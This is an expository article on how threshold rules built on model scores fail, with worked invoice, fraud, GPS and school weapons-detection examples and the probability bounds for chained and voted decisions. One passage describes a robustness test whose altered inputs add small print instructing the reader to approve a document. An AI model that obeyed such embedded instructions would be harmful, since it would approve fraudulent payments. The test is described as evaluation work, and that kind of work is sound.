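# Why hand-written rules built on machine-learning outputs are brittle

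## Rules that treat a model's guess as a fact

In computing, a rule is an instruction that a person writes in the form "if this condition holds, do that". Programs made of such rules, called expert systems, were among the first commercial successes of artificial intelligence. Engineers built them in the 1970s and 1980s by storing the knowledge of a physician or a chemist as a large set of rules. A person usually supplied the facts of each case. For example, a doctor typed in symptoms and laboratory results, and the program applied its rules to draw conclusions.

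Many programs now get their facts from a machine-learning model, which is software trained on examples. The model might estimate that a photograph shows a bicycle, a payment is fraudulent or an email is a complaint. Hand-written rules then brake a car, block the payment or forward the email as if a person had confirmed the estimate. The estimate is usually right, but the rules run the same way when it is wrong. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) calls this combination of model and rules the most common design in working systems for risk decisions.

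### From score to action

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. For each input it returns a label, such as "fraud" or "not fraud", and usually a *score*, a number for how strongly the evidence favours that label. Any output a trained model gives for one input, whether a label, a number or text, is a *guess*, because it may be wrong. A rule's condition must be either true or false, so the programmer picks a *threshold*, a fixed score above which the program treats the guess as true. With a threshold of 0.8, a photograph that scores 0.83 for "bicycle" counts as a bicycle, and every rule about bicycles applies to it.

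According to *Transaction risk prevention*, from the payment company Stripe, the models in its fraud-screening product, Radar, give each payment a risk score from 0 to 99. By default, 65 or above means elevated risk, 75 or above means high risk, and Radar blocks high-risk payments. In the sample records, a payment with a score of 92 is blocked, one with 68 is sent for manual review, and one with 23 goes through. Merchants on some plans can add their own rules in the form "{action} if {attribute} {operator} {value}". One example in Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* combines a fact with a model's guess by blocking a payment if the card comes from outside the United States and the risk level is elevated. Stripe has since marked the default block rule as deprecated, and its *Risk setting and risk controls* recommends newer settings that adjust several thresholds for the merchant. A score must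 still cross a threshold to trigger an action, and a payment just over the threshold is treated the same as one far above it.

A score of 0.9 means a 90 percent probability only if the model has good *calibration*, which means that its scores match observed frequencies, so nine in ten guesses scored 0.9 are right. Suppose a model gives 1,000 payments a fraud score of 0.9 and investigators later find fraud in 600 of them. The model may still rank payments usefully, but its score of 0.9 corresponds to a 60 percent probability of fraud. *ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, describes the score as "typically the probability of fraud given the features", but only a comparison with outcomes can show whether this is true of a particular model. Similarly, a Stripe score of 75 does not by itself mean that three in four such payments are fraudulent.

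A program can also *abstain*, which means passing the case to a person or another procedure, as Radar did with the payment that scored 68. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) describes a model that returns YES, NO or TBD. TBD is an abstention, and it can go to human review or trigger a search for more evidence.

### The invoice program

In an invented example, a company receives 10,000 documents a month. Four models guess whether each document is an invoice, whether the supplier is known to the company, whether the amount is below 1,000 euros, and whether the document is new rather than a duplicate. Each guess is right 97 percent of the time. Under a single rule, the program pays without a clerk seeing the document if all four answers are yes; otherwise, a clerk takes over.

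At 97 percent accuracy, each model makes 300 wrong guesses a month, and the four together make 1,200. The number of wrong payments that result depends on which way the guesses are wrong and whether the models make errors on the same documents, neither of which the accuracy figure measures.

The program is a small *rule chain*, a term that covers both a rule that combines the guesses of several models, as here, and a series of rules in which one conclusion feeds the next. (The company would have both if every automatic payment added the supplier to a list of trusted firms that a later rule checked.) *A Modern Dilemma*, an engineering article from the US bank Capital One, describes another small rule chain. A program advises an estate agent when one model estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a house sells within ten days and a second model estimates a less than 50 percent chance of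 a price cut.

The reliability of a guess also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all cases examined that are what the model is looking for. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 documents are duplicates, a base rate of 1 percent, and that the duplicate model is right 97 percent of the time on both duplicates and new documents. It correctly flags 97 of the 100 duplicates, but it also flags 3 percent of the 9,900 new documents, or 297. About three in four of its 394 flags are therefore false, even though the model is as accurate as the company believes.

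The 97 percent was measured on test documents. If the largest supplier redesigns its invoices in January, the models will receive inputs unlike those they were trained on, and the figure may no longer hold, even though nobody has changed the program. Such a difference between the inputs used in training or testing and those in daily use is called a *distribution shift*. The problem is worse in fraud detection because fraudsters change their methods on purpose. Aparício and colleagues describe an alert rule that works well when analysts add it but ends up flagging only legitimate transactions.

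*Error amplification* occurs when final decisions are wrong more often than the guesses they rest on, or when their errors do more harm. In a program that only sorts documents into folders, a wrong "known supplier" label makes a clerk spend a minute searching, but in the payment program the same error can send 900 euros to a swindler.

### Three kinds of brittleness

A *brittle* system works until its input changes slightly, then fails badly. For example, a rule might require a clerk to approve invoices above a certain amount. If a stain hides the last digit of "9,400", the model that reads the amount may output 940, and the rule then lets the invoice through without approval.

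Rules can omit a case. This was the classic complaint about expert systems, and people who write rules by hand still have this problem. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) describes security rules as "by their very nature, somewhat brittle", and found the rules that a language model wrote about as brittle as those of human experts. In the invoice program, a known supplier might send a new and genuine invoice for 600 euros, for goods that never arrived. All four guesses would be right, but the program would still pay because nobody wrote a condition about delivery.

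A small change to the input can also flip a model's guess, such as replacing one letter of a supplier's name with a similar-looking one or adding a line of small print that instructs the reader to approve the document. *Decision Models* (2026) tests for this with 35 pairs of inputs, one clean and one altered. Of the alterations, 15 change characters and 20 insert an instruction. A model gets credit for a pair only if it decides both versions correctly. The same evaluation includes 25 pairs in which a fact that matters does change, which is a sensible addition because a model that ignored every change would otherwise look perfectly robust.

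The remaining problem, that sound rules can receive wrong guesses, is particular to rules built on machine-learning outputs. Suppose that, without any tampering, the supplier model makes one of its ordinary 3 percent of errors and mistakes an unknown firm for a known one with a similar name. The rule states the company's policy correctly, but the program still pays a stranger. A clerk might have noticed that the bill is for scaffolding and that the company has never built anything. A *sense check* tests whether a guess is plausible given everything else known about the situation. The payment rule has no such check, since it takes in only four answers. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) observe that "a fluent wrong reading looks like a right one".

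When such a rule fails, it can be hard to tell whether the model or the rule was at fault. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a transaction that scores 0.72, passes because review starts at 0.75, and later proves fraudulent. The model may have scored it badly, or 0.75 may have been the wrong threshold for that type of transaction. Data scientists own the model, a business or compliance department owns the rules, and perhaps neither group fully understands how the two interact.

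### Why engineers build this way all the same

The company could instead use *end-to-end learning*, training a single model on past documents and the clerks' decisions to pay or refuse, with no hand-written rules between the raw input and the final action. In *Combining rule engines and machine learning*, nlathia, a practitioner at the British bank Monzo, reports that teams often start with a rule engine and that it is "fantastically rare" for machine learning alone to replace it. This is one person's experience, but it is plausible that it might be typical.

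One reason for using rules is control, because a company knows some things for certain and wants the program to act on them every time. Capital One's article recommends rules where people know the exact logic, and machine learning where they want a prediction but cannot say exactly how to make it. A Stripe merchant, for example, can allow every payment from its own call centre, or send every prepaid-card payment above 1,000 dollars to review. Handschuh and colleagues write that a language model needs rules around it when, among other cases, some actions must never happen or an answer must aggregate over many objects. In their test on 100 agreements, a model working alone at a low-effort setting did not produce an exact and complete list for any of six questions. When the model read the documents and rules built the lists, all ten answers were correct. They built the rule engine themselves,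 so their results call for some caution, though they also report cases that favour the model alone. When there were few rules to apply, a reasoning model with the rules in its prompt was not measurably less accurate than the combination.

Rules are also easy to change, because a threshold is one number, whereas retraining a model takes data and time. When Meta decided in January 2025 to remove less content, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Stripe lets a merchant simulate a new rule on the last six months of charges and then apply it to, say, 5 percent of matching payments before enforcing it on all of them.

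How easy a rule is to change depends on *semantic modularity*, the property that a rule stays valid whatever else is known, so that people can write and change rules one at a time. "If the company has already paid this invoice, do not pay it again" is modular in this sense, but "If the invoice number is new, the document is not a duplicate" is not, because it fails when a clerk learns that the supplier has reissued old invoices under new numbers. Rules can also interfere through their priorities. Aparício and colleagues point out that switching off a high-priority fraud rule lets lower-priority rules act, so a rule's own record is a poor guide to what it contributes. Their optimiser maintained the performance of two clients' systems with about 50 percent of the original rules for one and about 20 percent for the other, apparently because adding rules had been easier than finding out which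 ones still had an effect.

Hand-written rules also help auditors and lawyers because they leave a record that a person can read. The system in *AI Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation* (2026) logs every decision with the identifier of the active rule, a fragment of the evidence and a version number. It ranks regulatory rejections above risk blocks, and risk blocks above business approvals, so a match with a legal prohibition overrides any model score. If false alarms increase, operators adjust thresholds and leave the legal rules alone. An auditor can see that a score of 0.72 fell below 0.75, but can't tell from the rule why the model produced 0.72.

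### Where rules act on guesses now

*Machine Learning in the Wild* (Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues, 2026) examines 173 open-source projects in areas it maps to the high-risk categories of the EU's AI Act. A model's output drives decisions in 45 of them, 36 of which have no human in the loop. Forty process the output in some way before acting on it. Seven use a confidence threshold, and the paper's examples are a phishing filter that blocks an email above 80 percent and a drone detector that raises an alert at 90 percent. The sample includes only Python projects that depend on one popular software library, so it is weak evidence of how often commercial products do the same.

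Nine of the 45 projects concern autonomous driving. One sends sensor data to a vision-language model and applies the answer directly to throttle and brake. Elsewhere, expert-written rules keep a recommended acceleration within physically plausible limits. These rules limit the damage from a wrong guess about the road but don't detect the error. The software in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 also included rules that acted on a model's guesses.

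Content moderation explicitly separates a model's guess from the action taken on it. Meta's *how enforcement technology works* describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system that determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to human reviewers. A case at the chat platform Discord shows how much harm a fault in this second step can do. In July 2026 Discord acknowledged that it had wrongly banned more than 8,000 users since May, according to Level Up's *Discord Unknowingly Banned Thousands of Users for Weeks Due to AI Moderation*. Users traced the bans to harmless pictures with grid patterns, such as chessboards, spreadsheets and, according to Origo's *Ok nélkül letiltott 8 ezer felhasználót a népszerű csevegőprogram* (2026), the grey-and-white squares that represent a transparent background. Discord's system compares uploads with a database of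 known harmful material. It had produced false matches before, but a moderator normally reviews a match before any ban. This time a bug skipped the review, so false matches led directly to bans. Discord has not disclosed which content set off the false matches, so the part that a trained model played in them remains unclear.

Language models have brought this design into office work. At Monzo, when no hand-written rule can place a customer's chat, topic classifiers take over, and a "yes" from one of them routes the conversation to specialised staff. Other builders trust the model much less. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) presents QueryProof, a program that answers business questions from a database. It uses a small language model only to identify which metric a phrase means and which query computes it, and it validates every field of the reply before the reply can affect the outcome.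 Handschuh and colleagues similarly record a model's stated confidence as a number but never treat it as truth, and they accept a statement only if the words the model quotes occur in the source document. This strict quote rule works less well when the model is weak. With a small open model, it rejected correct values, and extraction accuracy was 45 percent, compared with 60 percent for the same model without the rules.

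## What is lost when a score becomes a yes or a no

The invoice program might apply the threshold with the line "known = (score > 0.8)". If the supplier model returns 0.83, "known" becomes true, and later rules read only that variable. The 0.83 may remain in a log file, but it has no further effect on the decision.

If the scores are calibrated, reducing them to "true" discards a lot of information. Of 100 suppliers that score 0.83, about 17 are strangers, compared with one of 100 that score 0.99. Suppose the company then learns that an invoice came from an unfamiliar email address. This should cast serious doubt on a supplier that scored 0.83 and perhaps little on one that scored 0.99, but a program that kept only "true" has to treat both the same.

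### Estimates used as facts

In *Uncertain&lt;T&gt;*, Bornholt, Mytkowicz and McKinley (2014) trace the problem to programming languages. Ordinary data types can store a number or a true-or-false value, but not how uncertain that value is. They describe three "uncertainty bugs" that result, and propose a new data type to fix this. Programmers treat estimates as facts, calculate with them in ways that compound the errors, and ask yes-or-no questions of data that can only support a probability.

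Their main example is GPS, which returns a position together with an error radius. They surveyed the 100 most popular apps on Windows Phone and the 100 most popular on Android, and found that 22 percent of the Windows Phone apps and 40 percent of the Android apps used GPS for location. Only 5 percent of the Windows Phone apps that used GPS read the error radius, and only one, Pizza Hut's, acted on it. The survey is too old to describe today's apps, but it shows that supplying a measure of uncertainty doesn't make programmers use it.

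One experiment showed how errors compound by computing a walker's speed every second from GPS positions. The average was a believable 3.5 miles per hour (mph), but the computed speed was above 7 mph, a running pace, for 35 seconds and at one point reached 59 mph. Speed depends on two positions, both uncertain. If each is accurate to within 4 metres 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the distance between them is accurate only to within √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 metres, 95 percent of the time. Over one second, that is an error of 12.7 mph. Over ten seconds, the same error in distance would amount to only 1.3 mph.

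A yes-or-no question can turn measurement error into a penalty. Suppose a program issues a ticket whenever the measured speed exceeds a limit of 60 mph. A driver actually travelling at 57 mph, with GPS accurate to 4 metres, has a 32 percent chance of a ticket from random noise alone, even though the rule has the correct speed limit and the GPS is working as well as a phone's GPS could.

The paper also has a machine-learning example, a neural network called Parrot that approximates the Sobel operator with an average error of 3.4 percent. The Sobel operator is a standard formula for how sharply brightness changes at a point in an image. A one-line rule reports an edge wherever Parrot's output exceeds 0.1. In a test on 500 examples, the rule found every real edge, but 36 percent of the edges it reported were false.

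The 3.4 percent is the size of a numerical error and the 36 percent is the share of reports that are wrong, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, an engineer who knew only the first figure would hardly have expected the second. An error of a given size can reverse the answer when the true value is close to 0.1 but is harmless when it is far away, so the number of wrong answers depends on how many cases lie near the threshold. For one false edge, Bornholt and colleagues sampled many alternative networks that fitted the training data well and found only a 70 percent probability that the value exceeded 0.1. The rule had simply reported an edge.

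### The jump at the threshold

A program with a threshold of 0.5 treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 alike, and treats 0.49 and 0.51 as opposites even though the evidence behind those two is practically the same. Moving the threshold only moves this problem to other scores. A program that scores each document once will treat borderline documents somewhat arbitrarily. When a program scores the same object many times a second from camera images, its decisions can also flicker. If a bicycle scores 0.49, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.51 in successive frames, a braking rule switches off, on, off and on again although nothing on the road has changed.

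Even slight noise can cause wrong decisions when the true value sits on a threshold. Bornholt and colleagues tested this with the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid in which a living cell survives only if two or three of its neighbours are alive. They added random noise to each reading of a neighbour, so a true count of 3 could come out as 3.02, which the rule treats as overcrowding. The program got about 8 percent of its decisions wrong at every noise level they tried. Reading each neighbour several times before deciding reduced the errors considerably, but noisier readings had to be repeated more times.

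Engineers often deal with flicker through *hysteresis*, which means using one threshold to switch on and another to switch off. A thermostat might start heating at 19 degrees and stop at 21, so a reading that wobbles around 20 changes nothing. A program could accept an object as a bicycle once its score passes 0.8 and drop it only when the score falls below 0.6. Engineers can also make the program wait until several readings in a row have crossed the threshold. If the speed trap required three readings above 60 mph with independent errors, the innocent driver's chance of a ticket would fall from 32 percent to about 3 percent.

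Both methods have drawbacks. Waiting misses more real speeders: by the same arithmetic, a driver who is actually doing 63 mph would get a ticket 31 percent of the time instead of 68 percent. Waiting also takes time. If a program must detect a bicycle in ten frames and the camera takes ten frames a second, it loses a full second, in which a car at 60 kilometres per hour travels 17 metres. Uber's test car in Tempe held back emergency braking for one second, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms. Hysteresis makes a program slow to drop a wrong label, because a shadow that once scored 0.81 stays labelled a bicycle for as long as it scores 0.65. Neither method helps against an error that persists, since a shadow that scores 0.9 in every frame will pass any waiting period.

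### Choosing the threshold from the costs

Programmers often choose a round number such as 0.5 or 0.8, but there is a way to calculate the threshold. Let p be the probability that a rule's condition is true. If the program acts and the condition is false, it causes a false alarm, with cost F. If it holds back and the condition is true, it causes a miss, with cost M. Acting therefore costs (1 − p) × F on average, and holding back costs p × M. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

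p > F / (F + M)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version in which correct decisions can have costs too.

In the invoice program, the action is to pay without a clerk. Suppose a wrong payment costs the company 500 euros on average and a needless delay costs 20. The threshold is then 500 / 520, or about 0.96. An invoice with a 90 percent probability of being in order should go to a clerk, because paying it costs 50 euros on average and delaying it costs 18. Here p is the probability that the whole payment is right, which is a stricter condition than any one of the four guesses being right.

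The company may also use the guess "known supplier" to choose a folder for the document. If a misfiled document and a needless manual filing each cost 50 cents of a clerk's time, the threshold for filing is 0.5. The program should then file a document that has an 80 percent probability of coming from a known supplier, but it should not pay the invoice automatically, even if everything else about it is certain. No single threshold for "known" gives both results. A threshold of 0.96 would make clerks file many documents by hand unnecessarily, while 0.5 would let the program pay too many invoices from unknown suppliers. The programmer has to keep the probability and give each rule its own threshold.

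Bornholt and colleagues set a different threshold for each message in a small fitness app that encourages people to walk faster than 4 mph. The app praises users if they are more likely than not walking faster than 4 mph, but reminds them to speed up only if the probability that they are walking slower is over 90 percent. By the cost formula, a threshold of 0.9 means that an undeserved reminder is nine times as bad as a missing one. That seems about right, since users who get undeserved reminders might delete the app.

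Costs can also differ from case to case under the same rule. In Elkan's credit-card example, a bank earns 2 percent of a legitimate payment and loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank 20 dollars because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth 20 dollars because it may prevent further fraud. The bank should therefore refuse a 100-dollar payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15 percent, but a 1,000-dollar payment once it passes about 4 percent, even though a payment just above that threshold is very probably legitimate.

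All of this assumes that p is a probability. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, a programmer can take the threshold directly from the costs if the model is calibrated and there is enough representative data. (In its example, where a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm, the page gives the threshold as 1/5, but the formula gives 1/6.) If the invoice model's score of 0.97 corresponds to a probability of 0.90, the program will pay when it should have waited. Elkan notes that some classifiers rank cases well but give scores that are too close to 0 or 1, and he recommends finding the threshold for these by experiment.

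### When the thing looked for is rare

Most of the duplicate model's flags were false at a base rate of 1 percent, and the share of false flags grows as the target becomes rarer. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 99 percent, meaning it flags 99 of every 100 real cases, and a specificity of 99 percent, meaning it leaves 99 of every 100 harmless cases unflagged. If 1 case in 1,000 is real, then among 100,000 cases it flags 99 of the 100 real ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of its 1,098 flags are correct, or about 9 percent.

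A rule that treats each alarm as a fact is thus wrong ten times out of eleven, although the detector is right in 99 percent of all cases. Raising the sensitivity to 100 percent would hardly help, since it would add only one correct alarm. To make half the alarms right, the engineers would have to raise the specificity to about 99.9 percent. They could instead pass each alarm to a second check. If that check were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the detector's, about 91 percent of the alarms it confirmed would be right.

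The base rate also affects what a score means. Developers often make the rare class more common in the training set, because otherwise there would be too few examples of it. Elkan proves a formula for correcting the probabilities afterwards, which holds if only the base rate has changed. Suppose that when half of all cases are real, a score of 0.9 is a correct probability, equal to odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 case in 1,000 is real, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of just under 1 percent.

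Weapons scanners in Baltimore schools show the effect of a low base rate. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, Evolv scanners process 14,000 entries each morning at 27 city high schools. About 30 percent of entries trigger an alert, roughly 4,200 a day, nearly all for items such as laptops and drink containers. The school system reported no weapons found in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one. The scanners may be deterring students from bringing weapons, as one school official thought, but the figures would look the same if hardly anyone had ever brought one or if the scanners had missed some.

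A detector can be useful even when a high share of its alarms are false. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the expected loss depends on base rates and the harm of each error only through their product. If an event is 1,000 times rarer than its absence, but missing it does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best classifier is the same as for two equally common classes whose errors are equally harmful. Whether 9 percent is good enough depends on what the rule does next.

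### The alarm at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, police officers with guns drawn detained four teenagers who were waiting for a ride home outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Software had flagged one teenager's bag of Doritos as a possible gun.

The software, made by Omnilert, searches footage from existing security cameras for objects that resemble firearms. Matthews (2026) writes in *What is Omnilalert?* that alerts meeting a set threshold go to the company's own reviewers and then to the school. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the district's safety staff look at the image and either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody takes further action. Other administrators receive the same messages "for awareness purposes".

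The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and the safety staff had cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which treated the system's score as a fact about a person. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that, according to the students' lawsuit, the alert had a confidence rating of 90 percent. No court has yet ruled on the suit's claims.

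Maryland's inspector general for education investigated the case and found that the district had received thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1 percent of which required a call to the police, according to The Banner, a local news outlet. The lawsuit calls the rest false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. That goes a little further than the finding, since an alert could show a real gun, such as a police officer's, and need no response. But if alerts rated at 90 percent are anything like the others, the rating is not the probability that a gun is present.

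Omnilert's defence is essentially the cost formula. In a statement quoted in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the company says it sends anything that could be a firearm for review "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". If missing a gun is 1,000 times as bad as wasting a reviewer's time, the right threshold is about 0.1 percent, and nearly all alerts will be false. This reasoning is sound for an alert that takes a trained person two minutes to review. Sending armed police to a teenager needs a far higher threshold, because a false alarm could end in a death.

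The district's rule treated the two actions separately, and its reviewers made the right decision within two minutes. Its weakness was that it also sent the unverified alert to people who could call the police themselves. Fifteen people received it, ten of them in the police department. The cancellation came as a separate text message, and the principal told investigators that she noticed it only after she had enlarged the image on her phone and spoken to the police. The lawsuit alleges that she overrode it. Strictly speaking, the rule worked and a person acted outside it, but the rule had no step to make sure that everyone who had received the alert knew it was false.

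Human review seems to have failed at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida. Jacobs's *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* describes a detector from another company, ZeroEyes, whose analysts are supposed to confirm each detection before they notify anyone. The school still went into a "code red" lockdown over a student with a clarinet.

A lower threshold would not have prevented the opposite error at Antioch High School in Nashville, where a student shot and killed another student in January 2025. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that Omnilert's software was running but did not detect the pistol, because the gunman never brandished it in view of the cameras the software was monitoring.

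## How small errors add up along a chain of rules

The invoice program pays only if four guesses are all "yes", and each guess is wrong on 3 percent of documents. The share of documents with at least one wrong guess depends on how much the errors overlap.

If the four models always make errors on the same documents, perhaps because the scans are bad, at least one guess is wrong on 3 percent of documents, or 300 of the 10,000 that arrive each month. If no two models ever make an error on the same document, the error rates add up to 12 percent, or 1,200 documents. This sum is the highest rate possible, a limit called the *union bound*. If the errors are independent, meaning that an error by one model doesn't change the chance of an error by another, all four guesses are right with probability 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or 88.5 percent, so at least one is wrong on 11.5 percent of documents.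 This is close to the union bound because rare errors seldom coincide by chance.

Longer chains do worse. Ten independent guesses that are each 98 percent accurate are all correct 82 percent of the time, and twenty at 95 percent are all correct only 36 percent of the time. For the twenty, the union bound guarantees nothing, since twenty times 5 percent is 100 percent. If an engineer knows only that each guess is 95 percent accurate, the whole chain could be correct anywhere from 0 to 95 percent of the time.

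The union bound is more useful in reverse, for setting a limit on each model's error rate. If all twenty guesses must be right on at least 95 percent of documents, it is enough that each model is wrong on at most 0.25 percent, however the errors overlap. If the errors were independent, the limit would rise only to 0.256 percent.

These figures are shares of all documents, but the company may care more about the documents it pays. Suppose the program pays 2,000 of the 10,000 automatically. In the worst case, each of the models' 1,200 errors is a false "yes" on a different document in this group, so 60 percent of the payments are wrong.

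### What a valid argument guarantees

Logicians have studied the same problem in ordinary arguments. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, but people are rarely certain of their premises. The logician Ernest Adams worked out how uncertain the conclusion can then be. He defined a statement's *uncertainty* as the probability that it is false. His basic theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits originally to Suppes, is that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. This is because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the union bound limits the probability of that to this sum.

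In the invoice program, the premises are the four guesses and the rule "if these four conditions hold, the invoice is in order". If each guess about a particular invoice has an uncertainty of 3 percent and the rule is certain, the conclusion has an uncertainty of at most 12 percent. But the rule doesn't check delivery, so an invoice can meet all four conditions and still not be in order. If the probability of that is 1 percent, the limit rises to 13 percent. The theorem thus lets an engineer add the uncertainty from gaps in the rules to the uncertainty from the models' errors.

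This is reassuring for a few good guesses, but much less so for many. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975), give a partial converse. If an argument needs every one of its premises, the conclusion's uncertainty can equal the sum of the premises' uncertainties, and once that sum reaches 100 percent, the conclusion can be certainly false. Twenty premises that are each 5 percent uncertain are enough to make this possible. Adams and Levine mention the lottery paradox as an example. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, "this ticket will lose" is 99.9 percent probable for each ticket, yet the 1,000 statements together imply that nobody wins, which is certainly false.

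Their solution is redundancy, which means drawing conclusions that hold even if a few premises are false. Suppose 1,000 people tell a telephone survey that they are Democrats, and each report has an uncertainty of 2 percent. The conclusion that all 1,000 are Democrats has no guaranteed minimum probability, and if the errors are independent, its probability is about two in a billion. The conclusion that more than 900 are Democrats has an uncertainty of at most 20 percent, however the errors are related. On average 20 reports are wrong, so 100 or more can be wrong at most one time in five.

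Adams and Levine also weight premises by how much the conclusion needs them. For example, a payment rule might require a known supplier and either a matching purchase order or a manager's approval. The supplier guess counts in full, while the other two count half each because either is enough. If all three guesses are "yes" and each has an uncertainty of 3 percent, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 6 percent instead of 9. If the errors are independent, the actual figure is about 3.1 percent, almost all of it from the supplier guess.

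### When a wrong guess changes nothing

A wrong prediction matters only if it changes the decision. If the supplier model misclassifies an unknown supplier as known, the program will still send that supplier's 5,000-euro invoice to a clerk because the amount is too high.

The *influence* of a guess is the chance that flipping it alone flips the decision. *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (2009) defines it for inputs as random as coin tosses, but for a working program the relevant chance is over the documents it actually receives. If errors are rare and independent, and no more common where they matter, a good first estimate is:

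error rate of the decision ≈ sum over all guesses of (error rate of the guess × its influence)

This rule is first-order, meaning it ignores cases where several guesses are wrong at once. For the invoice program, it compares with the exact figures as follows.

| Document | Guesses that can flip the decision alone | First-order estimate | Exact, with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all four conditions | 4 | 12% | 11.5% wrongly refused |
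| Fails one condition | 1 | 3% | 2.7% wrongly paid |
| Fails two conditions | 0 | 0% | under 0.1% wrongly paid |

Here "refused" means the program doesn't pay automatically and a clerk has to look at the invoice. To pay a document that fails one condition, the program must get that condition wrong and the other three right, which has a probability of 0.03 × 0.97³. If the document fails two conditions, the program must get both wrong.

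Suppose that 6,000 of the 10,000 documents meet all four conditions, 3,000 fail one and 1,000 fail two. The program then wrongly refuses about 688 documents and wrongly pays about 83, so 7.7 percent of its decisions are wrong, although each model is wrong only 3 percent of the time. If a needless delay costs 20 euros and a wrong payment costs 500, the refusals cost about 13,800 euros a month and the wrong payments, though far rarer, cost about 41,500.

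The same rule can reduce the error rate when the mix of documents is different. If only 1,000 documents meet all four conditions, 2,000 fail one and 7,000 fail two, about 1.8 percent of decisions are wrong, which is lower than the error rate of any single model. Rule chains therefore don't always amplify errors. But the program now pays only about 946 invoices, and 61 of these payments are wrong. That is 6.4 percent of payments, up from 1.5 percent with the earlier mix, so the company's payments could become less reliable even as its overall accuracy improves.

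Influence also helps explain why some systems change their behaviour suddenly. *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) describes the Margulis-Russo formula, which applies to rules where changing an input from "no" to "yes" can never turn a "yes" decision into a "no". If every input becomes slightly more likely to be "yes", the probability of a "yes" decision rises at a rate equal to the sum of the influences. When that sum is large, a modest drift in the inputs can change the decision from almost always "no" to almost always "yes".

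The first-order estimate becomes unreliable when many guesses are wrong at once. Consider a majority vote over 101 inputs whose true values behave like fair coin tosses. By a formula in *The pivotal set of a Boolean function* (2024), each input has an influence of about 8 percent. If the program misreads 3 percent of the inputs, the first-order estimate is a 24 percent chance of a wrong result, but the real chance is about 11 percent because some of the errors cancel out. The estimate can also be too low, as it is for documents that fail two conditions. *Quantitative relation between noise sensitivity and influences* (2010) shows that a rule that gives both answers often must be very sensitive to noise, meaning small random changes across many inputs, if the squares of its influences add up to almost nothing. An engineer who tests such a rule by changing one input at a time could miss the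 problem entirely. The majority vote is not a rule of this kind, since its squared influences add up to about 0.64.

### Three models are not always better than one

Engineers can reduce the influence of each guess by running several models on the same question and taking the majority answer. If three models are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 72.9 percent of the time and exactly two are right 24.3 percent of the time. The majority is therefore right 97.2 percent of the time, which cuts the error rate from 10 percent to 2.8 percent.

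The gain depends on the errors being independent. If the three models always fail on the same cases, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time and the extra models add nothing. Adams and Levine calculate a worst case of 15 percent, which occurs when errors always come in pairs. Each of the three possible pairs of models is wrong together in 5 percent of cases, so each model is still wrong 10 percent of the time, but the majority is wrong whenever any model is. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) states that, in general, a majority can never be wrong more than twice as often as its members are on average.

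A rule that needs every guess to be right does best when all the errors fall on the same documents, while a majority vote relies on them falling on different ones. Three supplier models trained on the same old invoices might well all be wrong about the same lookalike name.

Language models share many of their errors. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a program was correct or whether evidence supported a claim. They assumed each vote comes from a hidden score crossing a cutoff, and estimated how strongly these scores were correlated, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average correlation was about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. The median was 1.00 between repeated answers from the same model,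 and taking the majority of three of these answers brought almost no improvement.

In their simplest model, where all voters are equally accurate and equally correlated, even an unlimited number of voters leaves an error rate of:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is each voter's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At 90 percent accuracy and a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives an error rate of about 4.9 percent, so a very large committee of such models would be wrong more often than three independent ones.

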